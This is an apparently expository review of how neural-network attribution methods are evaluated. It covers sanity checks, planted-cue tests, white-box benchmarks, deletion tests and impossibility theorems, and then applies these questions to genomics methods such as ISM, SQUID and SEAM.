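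Multiplying by the input can keep an attribution map looking similar even after the network's weights are randomized. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 10, and the network's slopes for them are 2, −3, 1 and 2. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 1, 20). If random weights change the slopes to −1, 4, −2 and −1, it gives (0, 0, −2, −10). The signs of the nonzero scores have changed, but the brightest pixel still has the largest absolute score and the black pixels still score zero.

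These tests did not include LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP without the final multiplication by the change from the baseline. Both methods' maps changed when the weights did, so the multipliers that DeepLIFT passes back do depend on what the network has learned. They also compared Integrated Gradients maps with and without the multiplication, using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. After randomisation, the maps' SSIM with the originals was about twice as high with the multiplication as without it.

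The multiplication mattered much less for text. In a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, both versions of Integrated Gradients changed when the weights did. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that each word's scores are summed over the numbers in its embedding, where positive and negative values tend to cancel. They recommend checking attributions with and without the multiplication, although without it the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

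Randomising a network's weights can expose a bad attribution method, but passing this test doesn't show that a method is correct. A list of random numbers calculated from the weights would pass, because it would change whenever the weights did, without explaining anything about the network.

Whether an attribution method fails a sanity check also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used constructed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, saliency maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the object a trained network uses is often also the most prominent one, so a map that traces edges can look right for any network.

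### Planting a cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds when they were shown without an animal, so it had clearly learned to use them. The ideal map in this test assigns all the attribution to the background, although the network may also have used the animals to some extent.

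They compared each method's maps with the ideal map and with a relaxed version, which weights the ideal map by the method's own attribution for the background alone. They also explained pictures of clothing using two networks, one trained on clothing and one on handwritten digits. These two networks had learned different things, so their attributions should differ. All the columns show SSIM except the last, which shows rank correlation:

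| Method | Background, ideal map | Background, relaxed map | Two networks, appearance | Two networks, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

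All six methods highlighted the background, and neither family did clearly better. The relaxed map is a weak standard because a method can match it by being consistent with itself. VarGrad, which scores pixels by how much their gradients vary under noise, reached 0.98 on the relaxed map but only 0.075 on the ideal one.

Guided backpropagation did about as well as KernelSHAP on the planted background, even though its pixel rankings for the two clothing networks were quite similar. A method that mostly traces edges will highlight a bamboo forest whether or not the network uses it. The study did not include DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP.

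Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks with 10% of the labels wrong. For a given training image, they compared the attributions from a network trained with its correct label and a network trained with the wrong one. The SSIM between them was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so attributions are unlikely to reveal mislabelled images. The attributions may still be faithful, since two networks can rely on the same part of an image and classify it differently.

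Finally, 54 people rated from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell each of several dog-breed classifiers. They saw the predictions along with attributions from saliency maps, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. With these three methods, respectively, a normal network received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, and one that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. People rejected networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. So people can remain unconvinced of a problem even when an attribution shows it.

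In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a highlighted cue shows that the network learned it. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did.

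The first network learned to use the watermark. The chance that it scored a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals. But the attributions were similar for all three networks. Pixels in the watermark's area got about twice the average score when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in training explained only 2% to 3%.

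Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow visually prominent features. They tested Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and Gradient SHAP, which is similar to Integrated Gradients but uses random baselines. They did not test LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP or plain saliency maps, so the result may not apply to those methods.

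Part of the effect probably again comes from multiplying by the input. With the colour code reversed, so that 0 meant white instead of black, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area lower scores than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did so for two of the three networks. Reversing the code changes an all-zero baseline from black to white, so a pale watermark is then close to the baseline.

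Their test also measures whether a feature is informative, not whether the network uses it. Suppose x1 is a useful signal plus a watermark, and x2 is the watermark alone. A network that computes x1 − x2 recovers the signal. On its own, x2 carries no information about the class, but the network's output depends on it, so a faithful attribution assigns it importance. The network trained without watermarks was also slightly less accurate on pictures with watermarks, so the watermarks affected its outputs.

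These points don't fully explain why the network that relied on the watermark had almost the same scores as the one for which the watermark was uninformative. But Clark and colleagues used absolute scores, which would hide any difference in whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog" or "cat".

### Explaining a model whose workings are known

Researchers can avoid guessing what a network uses by testing explanations on a simpler model instead. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) used logistic regression and naive Bayes on 20 tabular datasets. In both models, the log-odds of a class equal a constant plus one term per feature, and the researchers treated these terms as the true attribution. For logistic regression, each term is the feature's value times its coefficient.

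They compared them with scores from LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in output. LIME and KernelSHAP used 5,000 samples per explanation. In each cell, the first number is for logistic regression and the second for naive Bayes. The last row is the local Lipschitz estimate from the previous section, where lower is better:

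| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.70, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.47 | 0.65, 0.69 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.397, 0.278 | 0.385, 0.253 | 0.394, 0.274 |
| Sensitivity to input shifts | 2.17, 2.62 | 0.17, 0.44 | 0.19, 0.90 |

LIME was the least robust method for both models, but it was the most accurate by Euclidean similarity and by cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of scores have similar proportions. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure robustness and accuracy separately.

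The cosine result is stronger evidence than the Euclidean one. The differences in Euclidean similarity are tiny, and the study's worked example calculates it as a plain distance, where smaller is better. If the averages used the same formula, LIME would come last. Another table also swaps the labels of the two measures. Permutation did best on rank correlation, which Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer.

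The order of the methods also depended on how the features were scaled. The table uses standardised features, which have a mean of zero. When each feature was instead scaled using its minimum and maximum, LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15, while KernelSHAP's stayed at 0.40. KernelSHAP then also beat LIME on the other two measures of accuracy.

The "true" scores also depend on a choice of baseline. If a feature has a coefficient of 2 and a value of 0, its term is 0, but if its average value is 1, its Shapley value relative to the average is −2, which is correct for that comparison. Some of KernelSHAP's apparent error may therefore come from a difference in baseline.

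This benchmark also can't rank surrogates against gradient methods. Gradient × input would get a perfect score on logistic regression, because the slope of the log-odds is the coefficient, but that score would be no evidence of how well the method explains a deep network. A failure is more informative, because a method that fails on a simple model is unlikely to do well on a complicated one.

### Deleting the top features

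A deletion test works on any network. The researcher replaces the features with the highest attribution scores, runs the network again and takes a large fall in the output as evidence that the scores were right. The method that does best can depend on what replaces the features, as the earlier comparisons of blurred and random pixels showed. Tomsett and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found that such tests rank methods inconsistently.

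Deletion tests can mislead when features are redundant. In the saturated network from earlier, deleting only one feature doesn't change the output, so the correct Shapley values of 0.5 each seem wrong until the test deletes both.

Deletion, like surrogate methods, produces inputs unlike those the network was trained on, so the output may fall only because parts of the image are missing. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) addresses this by deleting the top-ranked features from the training data and retraining the network. The new network has been trained on such images, so a fall in its accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information.

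ROAR retrains the network after removing inputs, so it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same value, and the original network uses only the first. A faithful attribution ranks the first column highest. If the researcher deletes that column and retrains, the new network can use the second column and be just as accurate, so the faithful attribution looks wrong. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also point out that the retraining takes a lot of computation.

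A deletion test is most useful when the analyst cares about the deletion itself, for example because a sensor might fail. The test then directly measures whether the attribution scores predict the deletion's effect.

### How much the methods disagree

When no test can show which attribution is right, people may check whether different methods agree. Krishna and colleagues found little agreement in the comparison mentioned at the start.

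Šarčević and Frid measured agreement in their study of depression and brain activity, published in May 2026. They used five methods to rank the 19 electrodes: DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, occlusion and permutation. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer to find the important parts of an input. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is the share of electrode pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

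| Methods compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and GradCAM | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients and permutation | 0.89 |
| GradCAM and permutation | 0.87 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the others | 0.36 to 0.44 |

A tau of 0.93 means that two methods agree on the order of about 96% of pairs, and a tau of 0.4 means that they agree on 70%. Integrated Gradients, which needs gradients, agreed much better with permutation, which needs only queries, than with DeepSHAP, so the disagreement doesn't follow the division between the two families. The comparison did not include LIME or KernelSHAP.

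The setup may have increased some of these differences. GradCAM identifies important moments but not important electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient × input, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients. They say they used true positives for Integrated Gradients but don't mention this restriction for DeepSHAP. They also used 40 training recordings as baselines for DeepSHAP, but a zero signal or random noise for Integrated Gradients. The rankings are averages over many recordings, so methods with similar rankings could still give different results for individual patients.

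They also report that DeepSHAP had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.185, and take this to mean that its scores are concentrated. But a lower Gini coefficient normally means that scores are spread more evenly.

Attribution methods can agree and still be wrong. On the saturated network at (1, 1), saliency maps and gradient × input both give each feature a score of zero, although removing both features would change the output to 0.

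### What scores that add up cannot reveal

Even a perfectly calculated attribution can't answer every question about a network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the network's output minus its average output over the baselines. It is linear if, whenever a network is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

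Consider three networks with a single feature, explained at x = 1 with a baseline of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A complete method has to attribute the whole change in output to the only feature, so the score is 1 in all three cases. But a slight increase in x raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged, and an analyst can't tell from the score which of these will happen. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP also give 1 each time, because their scores add up to the change from the baseline.

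The general proof uses the same idea. Bilodeau and colleagues pick any behaviour near the input and any score for the feature. They then adjust the network's output further away, where there are baselines, until the feature gets that score. Linearity lets them do this for one feature among many.

The theorem has two main assumptions. Some of the baselines must lie outside the range of changes the analyst is asking about. The possible networks must also include ones that behave in the chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can meet this second condition.

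The conclusion concerns any rule that uses the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly reports the second behaviour, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the first, in both cases for the network on which it does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

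Trained networks may be better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for certain baselines the score gives the wrong sign for the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They moved individual features by up to 10% of their range to see whether the output rose and how much it varied, then tried to predict the results from attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods performed close to guessing. Here too, the better and worse methods did not divide by family, since LIME did well alongside gradient methods that use only the network's behavior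 near the input.

Narrower questions can still be answered. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, as the last column of the table shows. How small the change must be depends on the network and can't be determined from the gradient alone. To find the effect of a larger change, the analyst can make the change and query the network. For example, the output of min(3x, 2 − x) falls from 1.1 to 0.9 when x rises from 0.9 to 1.1. This method needs only query access, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend it when the analyst can state the question exactly.

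The score of 1 also correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the input, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what happens when x rises slightly above 1.

### How much an explanation rules out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers what an attribution adds to the prediction itself. The prediction rules out some of the functions that the network might compute, and the attribution may rule out more. The paper calls the attribution informative if adding it leaves a less complex set of functions than the prediction alone, with complexity measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels.

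This requirement differs from faithfulness. An "explanation" that just repeats the network's output is perfectly faithful, but it adds no information beyond the prediction itself.

If the function is known to be linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it completely. The gradient is not informative if the function could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because such a function can have any slope at one point and take almost any values elsewhere, like the rippled copy in an earlier section. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for Shapley values on decision trees of unlimited depth, though Shapley values are informative for shallow trees. Their analysis also covers two kinds of explanation that don't score features, but it does not test DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP.

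This definition is demanding. Someone who wants to know the slope at one input can get it from the gradient, even when Günther and colleagues call the gradient uninformative. Training may also favour smoother functions than the definition allows for.

They show two ways to make a gradient informative. One is to know that the network's slopes and curvature stay below certain limits. The other is for the developer to guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Stability then adds information, because a gradient that stays the same across a region determines how the output changes within it. Checking a few nearby inputs does not guarantee this, since the function could still bend between them.

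## A direct test in genomics

Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by binding to short stretches of DNA. Each one binds best to a particular pattern of letters, called its motif, such as TGAGTCA for the transcription factor AP-1. A mutation in a binding site can change a gene's activity without changing the protein that the gene codes for. *Deep learning approaches for noncoding variant prioritization in neurodegenerative diseases* (Lan and Corces, 2022) reports that more than 90% of the variants that genome-wide studies have linked to traits and diseases lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome, where a mutation's effect is hard to work out.

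Biologists train networks to predict laboratory measurements from a DNA sequence, such as where a transcription factor binds or how accessible the DNA is to proteins. The network receives four numbers for each position, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0.

These networks allow a fuller comparison of surrogate and gradient methods than image networks do, because biologists already know many motifs and laboratories have measured the effects of thousands of individual mutations.

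### Changing one letter at a time

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) is the simplest attribution method for DNA. The analyst changes one letter, runs the network again and records the change in output:

ISM(l, c) = f(x with letter c at position l) − f(x)

Each position has three possible changes, so a sequence of 249 letters takes 747 queries, plus one for the original. ISM needs only query access, and each score is exactly what the network predicts for that mutation.

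Like any method that makes one change at a time, ISM can miss redundant features, such as two AP-1 sites when either is enough for full activity. Each score also depends on a single altered sequence, so it includes any error the network makes on that sequence.

### SQUID's surrogate

*Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) presents SQUID, a method that fits a surrogate to a network's outputs for many mutated versions of one sequence. SQUID imitates laboratory experiments that measure the activity of thousands of variants of a sequence, but it uses the network's predictions instead of measurements.

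SQUID usually makes 100,000 variants of the sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%. An AP-1 site with 100 letters on either side is 207 letters long, so a variant has about 21 changes on average. The site's seven letters all stay intact in about 48% of variants (0.9⁷), and 15% have two or more changes there, so the surrogate is fitted to many examples of the site both intact and damaged. Unlike photographs with grey patches, which are visibly artificial, the variants are all valid DNA sequences, although the network may not have been trained on anything quite like them.

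SQUID then runs the network on every variant and fits a surrogate with three parts. The first adds up a contribution from each letter:

φ = θ0 + Σ θ(l, c) x(l, c)

Here x(l, c) is 1 if letter c is at position l and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all positions and letters. The coefficients θ(l, c) are the attribution. The second part is a curve that converts this total into a predicted output:

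ŷ = g(φ)

The curve is a sum of 50 S-shaped functions, so it can flatten out at high or low activity. The third part is a noise model, p(y | ŷ), which describes how the network's outputs y scatter around the prediction ŷ. The network isn't random, so this "noise" is whatever the first two parts fail to capture. SQUID allows the scatter to be lopsided and to vary in width with activity level.

A small example shows why the curve matters. Suppose a network's output is 10 when a binding site is intact, 2 after either of two mutations, and 0 after both. The table compares an equally weighted linear fit with a surrogate that has a curve:

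| Mutations | Network | Linear surrogate | φ | g(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.5 | 0 | 10 |
| First only | 2 | 3.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Second only | 2 | 3.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |

With the curve, a contribution of −1 from each mutation reproduces all four outputs. The linear surrogate is wrong on every row and predicts a negative output when both mutations are present. The real network, ResidualBind-32, which predicts DNA accessibility, behaves much like this example. On one representative sequence, Seitz and colleagues found that almost any combination of two or more mutations in the AP-1 site brought the network's output close to its background level.

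The curve makes the coefficients harder to interpret, because doubling every coefficient and stretching the curve to match would leave the predictions unchanged. The coefficients are therefore in arbitrary units, and they don't add up to the network's output as DeepLIFT scores or Shapley values do.

SQUID is a generalisation of LIME. It chooses the coefficients θ, along with the parameters η of the curve and the noise model, to minimise

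−Σ π(x) log p(y(x) | φ(x), η) + Ω(θ, η)

where π is the distribution of altered sequences and Ω is a penalty, as in LIME. If g(φ) = φ and the noise has a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation s, then

−log p = (y − φ)² / 2s² + constant

and minimising this is the same as minimising LIME's squared error. Seitz and colleagues use this special case, with a penalty on the squared coefficients, as a linear surrogate to compare with the full model. They also tested LIME's original K-Lasso procedure.

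For one representative sequence, the R squared between surrogate and network was 0.584 for the linear surrogate and 0.862 for the surrogate with the curve. The curve also gave significantly better fits across 50 sequences. This R squared is the squared correlation on test variants. It is a weaker test of fidelity than the usual measure, because predictions that are all ten times too large can still have a correlation of 1.

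### Do similar sites get similar scores?

If a network recognises AP-1 sites in the same way throughout the genome, an attribution method should give them similar scores. Seitz and colleagues tested this with 50 genomic sites for each motif, all containing the motif's preferred sequence. They calculated attribution scores for each site and the DNA around it, then rescaled the scores so that sites with stronger effects would not dominate. Finally, they measured the straight-line distance between each site's scores and the method's own average over all 50 sites, where a smaller distance means more consistent scores.

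They compared SQUID with the methods that the original studies of each network had used, so no network had a complete set of rivals:

| Network | What it predicts | Motifs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualBind-32 | DNA accessibility in human cells | AP-1, SPI1, IRF1 | ISM, saliency maps |
| DeepSTARR | Activity of fly regulatory DNA | Dref, Ohler1, AP-1 | ISM, DeepSHAP |
| BPNet | Binding of mouse transcription factors | Oct4, Sox2, Nanog | ISM, DeepLIFT |

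SQUID was significantly more consistent in 17 of these 18 comparisons, and the difference in the other was not statistically significant. For AP-1 on ResidualBind-32, SQUID was also more consistent than both versions of LIME. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LIME were each compared with SQUID on only one network, and were never compared with one another.

The comparison with LIME suggests that the curve and noise model account for part of SQUID's advantage, because LIME's linear surrogate was fitted to the same kind of mutated sequences. Averaging over many variants probably accounts for some of the rest. For individual Nanog sites, SQUID's scores had fewer unexplained peaks around the motif than those of ISM or DeepLIFT, although all three methods' scores looked similar when averaged over 50 sites.

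Consistency with a method's own average measures robustness, not faithfulness, and a method that drew the same motif at every site would score perfectly. Some variation should remain, as Seitz and colleagues note, because neighbouring DNA can affect how a transcription factor binds. They judged from examples that SQUID was better at separating real differences from noise.

The measure also favours sparse scores. K-Lasso sets all but K coefficients to zero, and Seitz and colleagues noticed that its scores became more consistent as K fell, simply because fewer of them could vary. To make the comparison fair, they set SQUID's scores to zero in the same places. They didn't adjust for this with other methods, so a method that gives low scores to the surrounding DNA will look better even if those scores are wrong.

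Finally, the researchers chose the sites partly by hand. They ranked candidates using saliency maps or ISM, then removed some to leave 50 that looked functional and stood apart from other sites. If anything, the ranking should favour the methods SQUID was compared with, because those methods already showed a clear motif at the selected sites. But manual selection could have introduced unintended bias, and the result may not apply to the crowded or ambiguous sites that were left out.

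A second test used weaker sites, which differed from the preferred sequence by up to two letters. SQUID's scores were again closer to the average for strong sites than other methods' scores were. Seitz and colleagues conclude that SQUID is better at identifying weak but functional sites. The test does not fully support this, because it did not include similar-looking sites that were known not to work. Such controls matter because a method can wrongly highlight a weak site, as in the earlier BPNet example, where faulty DeepLIFT scores highlighted a weak GATA2 site that barely affected the prediction.

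### Scores before and after overfitting

Training a network for too long can make its output change erratically between similar sequences, even if its accuracy on new data stays the same. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues report in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* that attributions for DNA usually contain spurious scores, and that attributions for some networks contain many more of them than others.

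To test the effect directly, Seitz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 11,022 sequences of 200 letters to recognise where the transcription factor GABPA binds. They saved the network after 11 epochs (passes through the training data), when it did best on the validation data, and again after 211. By then it classified the training data almost perfectly, while its performance on the validation data had levelled off.

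They calculated attributions for 100 test sequences at both points and measured how much the scores had changed. SQUID's scores changed significantly less than those from DeepSHAP, SmoothGrad and saliency maps.

This is the most direct evidence that a surrogate can be more robust than gradient methods to further training, but it comes from one small network and one transcription factor. The test also left out the linear surrogate, so it can't show whether SQUID's robustness came from its curve and noise model or just from fitting many altered sequences. Seitz and colleagues also didn't report how much further training changed the network's outputs on those sequences. If the outputs changed a lot, a faithful attribution should have changed too.

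### Gradients that point away from valid DNA

DNA causes a further problem for gradients because the four numbers at each position, one for each base, always add up to 1, while a gradient describes what happens when each number changes separately. Increasing the number for A without reducing another produces an input that is not a DNA sequence. The training data contain no such inputs, so training does not control how the network responds to them.

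Suppose a network's slopes for A, C, G and T at one position are (3, 1, 0, 0). Adding 5 × (A + C + G + T − 1) to the network's output changes nothing for real DNA, where the expression in brackets is always zero, but it changes the slopes to (8, 6, 5, 5). Two networks can therefore agree on every possible DNA sequence and still have different saliency maps.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this part of the gradient. The correction subtracts the average of the four slopes at each position:

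corrected slope for c = slope for c − average slope over A, C, G and T

Both sets of slopes in the example then become (2, 0, −1, −1). *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that the improvement was consistent and statistically significant but small. It was largest where the gradients pointed furthest from valid DNA.

Seitz and colleagues subtracted these averages from every method's scores before comparing them, so the correction can't explain SQUID's advantage in the consistency test. The correction also doesn't remove real roughness in the network's response to valid sequences.

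SQUID queries only valid sequences, so the network's behaviour on other inputs can't affect its results. But its coefficients are ambiguous in a similar way, because adding 5 to all four coefficients at one position and subtracting 5 from θ0 leaves every prediction unchanged. Analysts resolve this by gauge fixing, which means choosing a convention such as making the four coefficients at each position average zero.

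### Predicting the effects of real mutations

Consistency tests compare a method with itself. Seitz and colleagues also compared attributions with laboratory measurements of nearly every single-letter change in 15 regulatory sequences linked to disease. The sequences were 187 to 600 letters long, and none of the networks had trained on these measurements. The table gives the correlation between attribution scores and measured effects, averaged over the 15 sequences:

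| Network | Saliency map | ISM | Linear surrogate | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

SQUID did better than every other method on all three networks, and the differences were statistically significant. Its correlation with the measured effects was 0.03 to 0.05 higher than ISM's. A correlation of 0.48 explains about 23% of the variation in those effects, compared with about 20% for 0.45, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

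The linear surrogate alone was no better than ISM on Enformer and slightly better on the other two networks. On those two, roughly two thirds or more of SQUID's improvement over ISM appeared only after adding the curve and noise model.

Saliency maps did much worse than the other methods. Seitz and colleagues scored each mutation by subtracting the original letter's score from the new letter's. Correcting the gradients would not have helped, because the correction subtracts the same average from both scores and leaves their difference unchanged. A more likely reason for the poor result is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas replacing one letter with another is a large change.

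This comparison leaves out DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, the two most widely used alternatives to a plain gradient. It therefore supports SQUID over ISM and saliency maps, but provides no evidence that SQUID predicts the effects of mutations better than DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP.

The comparison with ISM also measures agreement with laboratory results rather than faithfulness to the network. ISM gives the network's exact prediction for each single mutation. When SQUID differs from ISM and is closer to the laboratory result, it has smoothed over an error that the network makes. Seitz and colleagues suggest that surrogates could be a general way to improve such predictions, but an engineer looking for the network's mistakes would want to see the errors that SQUID removes.

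Part of the gain may also come from the scale of the scores. SQUID's coefficients describe effects before the curve is applied, while ISM's scores describe them afterward. The correlation used here depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order, so removing the curve could raise the correlation even if the mutations are ranked no better. A rank correlation would help show how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

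### Interactions between letters

An additive surrogate can't represent one mutation changing the effect of another, except through the curve. SQUID can also add a coefficient for each pair of letters at different positions:

φ = θ0 + Σ θ(l, c) x(l, c) + Σ θ(l, c, l′, c′) x(l, c) x(l′, c′)

Seitz and colleagues used this version on 50 sequences that each contained two AP-1 sites, 4 to 20 letters apart, and it fitted the network better than the additive version. Two damaging mutations within the same site had a positive interaction because the first had already stopped the site from working, so the second did little further harm. Mutations in different sites had a negative interaction. Losing both sites reduced the output by more than the two separate losses combined, so each site could partly make up for the loss of the other.

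The curve also affects the estimated interactions between mutations. In the small example with outputs of 10, 2, 2 and 0, a linear model with a pair term gives the two mutations an interaction of 0 − 2 − 2 + 10 = 6. With the curve, the interaction is zero, because the curve already accounts for the smaller effect of the second mutation. For a sequence with three AP-1 sites, the surrogate without a curve gave positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites, whereas adding the curve made some interactions positive and others negative. The uniformly positive interactions reflected how the output as a whole levelled off, not how particular sites affected each other.

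SQUID can also describe a motif outside its genomic context. The analyst inserts partly mutated copies of the motif into random DNA and fits the surrogate to those sequences. When Nanog and Sox2 sites were placed 0 to 32 letters apart, the strength of their interaction in BPNet rose and fell with distance, matching the turns of the DNA helix. Attributions for a single genomic sequence can't show this pattern, because each site has only one set of neighbours.

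### What SQUID costs

SQUID usually makes 100,000 queries, about 134 times as many as ISM needs for a sequence of 249 letters, and then has to fit the surrogate. DeepSHAP with 20 baselines needs only 40 forward and 20 backward passes for one output. According to SQUID's software page, a demonstration that predicts variant effects with DeepSTARR, a small network, should take 4 minutes on a V100 graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 sequences would take nearly three days on one V100. Seitz and colleagues therefore recommend SQUID for detailed study of a few important sequences rather than surveys of whole genomes.

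Pairwise surrogates are also limited by length. The number of pair coefficients for L letters is 16 × L(L − 1)/2:

| Length | Additive coefficients | Pair coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 79,200 |
| 249 | 996 | 494,016 |
| 2,048 | 8,192 | 33,538,048 |

Seitz and colleagues had difficulty fitting pairwise surrogates to sequences longer than about 100 letters. Even at that length, 100,000 variants provide little more than one output per coefficient.

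For longer sequences, an analyst can alter larger pieces of DNA instead of single letters. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) does this with a toolkit called CREME to find the stretches of DNA that raise or lower the gene activity that Enformer predicts. Like superpixels in LIME, the larger pieces cover more of the input but give less detail.

SQUID also needs a single number for each sequence, so the analyst has to sum the predicted profile or reduce it with principal component analysis, which finds the main way that profiles vary between sequences. Because SQUID needs only query access, it can explain older networks that its own software can't run. The software page recommends collecting those networks' outputs in one software environment and fitting the surrogate in another.

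### Many attributions at once

The same four researchers have since combined mutated sequences with a gradient-style method. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced SEAM, which usually starts with the same 100,000 variants at a 10% mutation rate but calculates an attribution for each one, by default with DeepSHAP. It then clusters variants with similar attributions and averages the attributions within each cluster to reduce noise.

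SEAM next looks at which letters the variants in a cluster share. It measures how varied the letters are at each position with Shannon entropy. With a 10% mutation rate, a position that has no effect on the clustering keeps its original letter in 90% of variants and has each of the other three in about 3.3%, so its entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 3 × 0.033 log₂ 0.033 ≈ 0.63 bits

If the entropy at a position is close to zero, nearly all the variants in the cluster have the same letter there, so the cluster's pattern depends on that letter. If the entropy is well above 0.63, the cluster consists of variants in which mutations have disrupted that position.

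In one fly sequence, this showed that a single mutation greatly reduced the predicted activity by turning an AP-1 site, which increases activity, into a site for the repressor TTK. ISM would have shown the fall in predicted activity, but not that a new site had appeared.

SEAM also separates a diffuse background, which stays almost the same across clusters, from the scores that change when a binding site is broken. At the promoter of the human gene PPIF (the DNA around the gene's starting point), subtracting the background made known motifs easier to see. The background varied with the proportion of G and C in the sequence. It was similar across attribution methods and across networks trained on two different measurements of accessibility, so it probably isn't an artefact of one method. But networks trained on related data could share a bias, and Seitz and colleagues say the background's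 exact origin is unclear.

SEAM needs more access to the network and more computation than SQUID when it uses DeepSHAP. With 20 baselines, 100,000 attributions take 2 million backward passes. The methods also have different purposes. SQUID summarises a neighbourhood with one set of coefficients, while SEAM looks for separate groups of sequences on which the network behaves differently.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review from the same laboratory, repeats that the computation SQUID requires restricts it to small regions. It also warns that a network can be accurate on new data but too rough for its gradients to be reliable. The review describes SQUID as one of several tools and does not report a new comparison with competing methods.

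### Tests by other researchers

The published evidence for SQUID comes from the group that developed it. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, came closest to an independent test. They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, ISM, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position affects a network's predictions at others. They mentioned SQUID but did not test it, although Zhou had written a separate implementation of it for the OmniGenBench software in 2025.

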